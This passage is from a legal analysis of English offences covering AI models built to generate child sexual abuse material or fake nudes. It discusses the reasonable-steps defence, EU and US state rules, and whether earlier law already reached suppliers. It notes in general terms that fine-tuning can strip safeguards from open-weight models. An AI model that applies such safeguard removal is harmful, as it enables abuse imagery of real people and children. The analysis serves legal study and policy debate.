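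Most of the published models Hawkins and colleagues counted are harder to judge, because they depict a real person without openly promising nudity. A LoRA of an actress facilitates a fake nude when a user combines it with an explicit base model, but that can't be sufficient on its own, or every accurate portrait model would be illegal. The circumstances would have to point to intimate pictures, for example because the uploader made the LoRA for a base model used almost entirely for pornography and illustrated it with suggestive samples.

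#### An unfiltered model that can do both

Suppose a fine-tuner trains a model on adult pornography and removes its safeguards. Most users make pictures of invented adults, which is lawful. The same model can also put a real woman's face on a naked body or produce sexual images of children.

Under section 99, the fine-tuner would rely on the lawful use. A prosecutor could reply that Parliament did not require fake intimate images to be the tool's only purpose, or even its main one. California's AB 621 refers to a service's "primary purpose", and the international treaty on hacking tools uses the word "primarily", but section 99 has no such wording. A court will still need some limit, since ordinary photo-editing software can also produce a fake nude. It could sensibly base that limit on whether the tool has features that are of little use for drawing invented people.

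Section 72 raises a similar difficulty. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who had proposed a broader offence, told the House of Lords that the government had narrowed hers to files "deliberately and exclusively" created for CSAM. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, spoke of models "designed specifically" to generate it. The section contains neither phrase. "Exclusively" can't be right, because a maker could then avoid the offence by training a CSAM generator to produce other images as well.

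Hanson's words could carry more weight in court. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1992), English judges have been able to consult a minister's clear statement about a bill if the resulting law is ambiguous. The fine-tuner would cite Hanson's statement to argue that a pornographic model does not become a CSAM generator just because nobody prevented it from depicting children. He would probably succeed, unless his training pictures, samples or conversations with users showed that he meant the model to depict children.

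### Taking "all reasonable steps" before a release

A defendant has a defence under section 99 if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to create intimate images without consent. This wording normally requires him to show that he more likely than not took those steps. Courts sometimes interpret such a burden more lightly to protect the presumption of innocence, but they have less reason to do so when the defendant is best placed to know the relevant facts, as a developer is with its own precautions.

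This defence is narrower than the one in section 50 of the Serious Crime Act. Under section 50, the court weighs the defendant's purpose against the seriousness of the expected crime, so an artist or researcher can point to the value of the work. Under section 99, a worthy purpose may persuade a reasonable person that the tool is not a nudification tool, but if it is one, the defence depends only on the precautions taken.

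An app operator can take precautions with every request. She could require each customer to prove by live video that he is the person in the photograph, refuse anyone who can't, and close the accounts of customers who try to cheat. With strict enough checks, she might have a defence even if her business sells only fake nudes.

A fine-tuner who publishes weights has to take almost all his precautions beforehand, because he can't later recall the file or check the consent of someone in a photograph on a stranger's computer. A court shouldn't expect him to take steps that are impossible after publication, but he knew about these limits when he chose to publish. For a dedicated nudification LoRA, keeping the weights private is an obvious reasonable step, and he almost certainly loses the defence if he publishes them anyway. Section 99 therefore leaves a little room for a nudification service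 that checks consent, but practically none for a downloadable file.

A court should not treat keeping weights private as a reasonable step for every model. If it did, nobody who published weights could use the defence, yet Parliament made it available to anyone charged under the section. If a model has substantial lawful uses but still falls within section 99, the court should look at the safeguards available when the developer released it.

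#### Do the safeguards survive?

Kamachee and colleagues gathered evidence suggesting that safeguards for downloadable models deter some users and slow others down, but that further training can undo many of these safeguards.

Filtering the training data is still a stronger precaution for open weights than attaching a filter to the finished program. A user can switch off an attached filter, but to undo data filtering, they have to collect the missing pictures and train the model on them.

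Safeguards still matter legally, because a step can be reasonable even if a determined person can defeat it. What the developer knew about a safeguard's weaknesses also matters. If a company's tests show that users can undo its only safeguard in an afternoon, and a stronger one would cost little, it has not taken *all* reasonable steps. A company that tests only the original model, and not fine-tuned versions, would also find the defence difficult, because it is common knowledge in the industry that people fine-tune open models.

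The developer should keep looking for better safeguards while it offers the file. Each new download is a further supply, so a safeguard that was adequate at release may be inadequate months later. Updating the official copy at least reduces the number of people who obtain the weaker version.

#### Testing without committing a crime

Developers have had a good reason not to test whether their models can produce CSAM, because a company that asks its model for CSAM to check the safeguards may itself commit the offence of making it. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, Hanson (2025) told the opposition in November 2025 that the government would add a defence for testing AI models for CSAM, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. The Act lets the government authorise suitable organisations to carry out these tests.

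A company that could realistically obtain authorisation has less excuse for not seeking it. But the scheme, which Kidron told the Lords "is permission, not obligation", doesn't require anyone to test.

### The vote on general-purpose models

Kidron tried to add the missing obligation in March 2026. Her amendment would have required providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess the risk that people would use their services to create CSAM. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to the communications regulator Ofcom or the National Crime Agency, and 14 days to agree on measures to reduce it. Providers outside the Online Safety Act that failed to do so would have faced penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

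Kidron's supporters mainly argued that purpose-built generators are only a small part of the problem. Lord Russell called them "the tip of the iceberg". Lord Pannick, a barrister, added that a statutory duty would help parents who sued a provider for damages. Hanson replied that the amendment would duplicate existing regulation and could create legal uncertainty. He preferred a new power to bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act. Kidron answered that officials had told her the power would cover only chatbots. Hansard records that the Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121.

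Even if the amendment had passed, it might have done little about open weights. It applied to a "provider of an online service", and a company that releases a file for people to run at home may not be providing an online service when they run it. A rule for developers of base models would have to apply when they release the model.

The vote confirms that sections 72 and 99 leave ordinary general models to other parts of the law. A base developer would have a weak defence if it cited the vote to show that Parliament considered it acceptable to release a model without a risk assessment. The peers who voted against the amendment may have objected to its drafting or preferred the chatbot power, and nothing in the debate suggests that they approved of careless releases.

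### Assisting someone to make the tool

Base developers may now be liable under the general law for helping fine-tuners make nudification tools. Under sections 45 and 46 of the Serious Crime Act, a prosecutor can't argue that a developer assisted a fine-tuner whose only crime was to assist users. But a fine-tuner who makes a nudification LoRA now commits a separate crime under section 99. Neither section 72 nor section 99 adds its offence to the Serious Crime Act's list of offences that courts must disregard. A prosecutor could therefore allege that the developer believed that someone would turn its model into a nudification tool and that publishing the weights would help.

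This belief could be easier to prove than a belief about users' pictures, because many fine-tuners publish their models with names, descriptions and download counts, while people make pictures in private. A developer whose last model attracted hundreds of nudification variants would struggle to claim that it expected none for the next one. The prosecutor also would not need to show that any woman in a photograph had refused consent, because that is not an element of the fine-tuner's offence.

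The argument follows from the wording of the two Acts, but it is untested. It is also in tension with the government's assurance to developers, although that assurance concerned the section 72 offence itself, not the general law on assisting it. The developer could still argue that it acted reasonably, and its safeguards would again be the main evidence. It could also argue that it expected the fine-tuners to work abroad, beyond the reach of section 99. Even so, a developer's lawyers should take the possibility seriously, since the maximum sentence for the people responsible would be three years instead of six months.

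### The EU ban

The EU's ban on AI systems for nudification has applied since 2 December 2026. It is part of the AI Act, which regulates companies and other organisations through administrative penalties. Breaching one of its prohibitions can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A breach is not in itself a crime, though a member state's criminal law may apply to the same conduct.

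The ban applies even to systems released under an open licence. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its requirements, but the exemption does not cover prohibited practices.

A fine-tuner might have a better argument in the Act's distinction between a model and a system. The preamble treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. An app operator supplies a system, but someone who uploads a bare LoRA could say that he has supplied only a component. A regulator would answer that the file has no other function and works as soon as a user loads it into common software. The English definition avoids this dispute by including "information in electronic form".

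Hobbyists may also fall outside the EU rules on placing systems on the market, which apply to supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. A company that gives away a model to promote its paid services is acting commercially, but a student who uploads a LoRA for fun probably isn't. The English offence is much stricter for individuals, because the student would be guilty if a reasonable person thought the LoRA was for making fake nudes.

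### American state laws

State legislatures in the United States have more reason to target tools directly, because federal law has no general offence of assisting a crime that never happens. Since July 2025, it has been a felony in Tennessee to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. This resembles section 72, but prosecutors must prove knowledge, and "specifically designed" is narrower than "made or adapted". The Tennessee offence covers a LoRA trained on abuse images, even if nobody has used it, but not a general model.

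An earlier Tennessee law, the ELVIS Act of 2024, allows people to sue over tools whose primary purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without authorisation. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of musicians, but it could also cover a non-sexual image LoRA of an actress, which neither of the new English offences would.

A bill introduced in Minnesota in 2025 would have required those who control nudification websites and software to prevent people in the state from using them, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The publisher of a LoRA downloaded 40 times in Minnesota could have faced penalties of up to $20 million. This requirement suits a website, which can block visitors from one state, better than a file that people have already downloaded.

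These laws differ from the California and Arkansas statutes on facilitation and missing safeguards, under which a claim depends on an unlawful image or on a service's continuing operation. A law that prohibits the tool itself can be enforced without a victim, but it is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A defendant charged in Tennessee could argue that some wholly artificial images are constitutionally protected and that a state can't ban software for making protected images. The state would reply that it regulates what the software does. The state's position is strongest for a model trained on photographs of real children, since making and using those photographs harms the children in them.

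### Did the general law have a gap?

The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes models that offenders have fine-tuned to generate CSAM as "not currently illegal". It reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to such models of 128 named abuse victims, and that offenders sell the models to each other for significant profits. If this trade was legal, the law had a serious gap.

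The statement is correct about possessing the files but misleading about selling them. Before the Act, no offence specifically covered CSAM generators, so police who found one on a computer could not charge its owner merely for having it. But someone who sells a generator to people they believe will use it is assisting them to make CSAM, which has been an offence under the Serious Crime Act since 2008. The factsheet discusses the laws on making, possessing and distributing CSAM but does not mention encouraging or assisting crime.

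Members of Parliament described the law similarly. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting)*, the MP Joe Robertson noted that creating and distributing AI-generated abuse images was "already an offence". A year later Jones said the same about non-consensual images of adults and told the Commons that the new offence "goes further" by criminalising developers. Both were comparing the tool offences with the crimes of users, so their remarks don't show that suppliers had been acting lawfully.

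Sections 72 and 99 cover some conduct that the Serious Crime Act did not, however good the evidence. Section 72 covers keeping a CSAM generator, which does not assist anyone else, and training one for one's own use, which is preparation for a crime. English law generally punishes an attempt only when a person has gone beyond preparation. Section 99 covers making a nudification tool for oneself.

The law also had a gap for fake nudes of adults, but it concerned users more than suppliers. Until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the creation offence into force on 6 February, a user who made such a picture and kept it to himself committed no crime that a supplier could assist. Under the general law, a supplier could be liable only for encouraging or assisting other offences, such as sharing. From February, he could be liable for encouraging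 or assisting creation too, less than five months before section 99 took effect. Many other countries still have no creation offence. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) found that a range of jurisdictions punish distributing sexual deepfakes, but a smaller, growing number punish creating them. A law against the tool changes much more in a country without a creation offence than it did in England.

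Someone who knowingly supplied abusers was hard to convict of assisting a crime, mostly because the prosecutor had to prove what he believed about strangers who might never be identified. Under sections 72 and 99, the question is instead about the tool, and a jury can answer it from the file, its description and the way he offered it. The sections also make some people guilty who would have been innocent before. A fine-tuner who honestly believed that every user would obtain consent, and never thought of the risk that some wouldn't, lacked the state of mind for assisting a crime, but he can be guilty under section 99.

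Parliament's decision to create a new offence is weak evidence that the old law did not apply. The same Act makes it a crime to help run a website with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. According to the factsheet, prosecutors already charge moderators and administrators of such sites under the 1978 Act, and the new offence is meant to reflect how serious their conduct is. Someone who sold a CSAM generator to abusers in 2024 can't be prosecuted under section 72, which did not exist then, but can still be prosecuted for assisting them.
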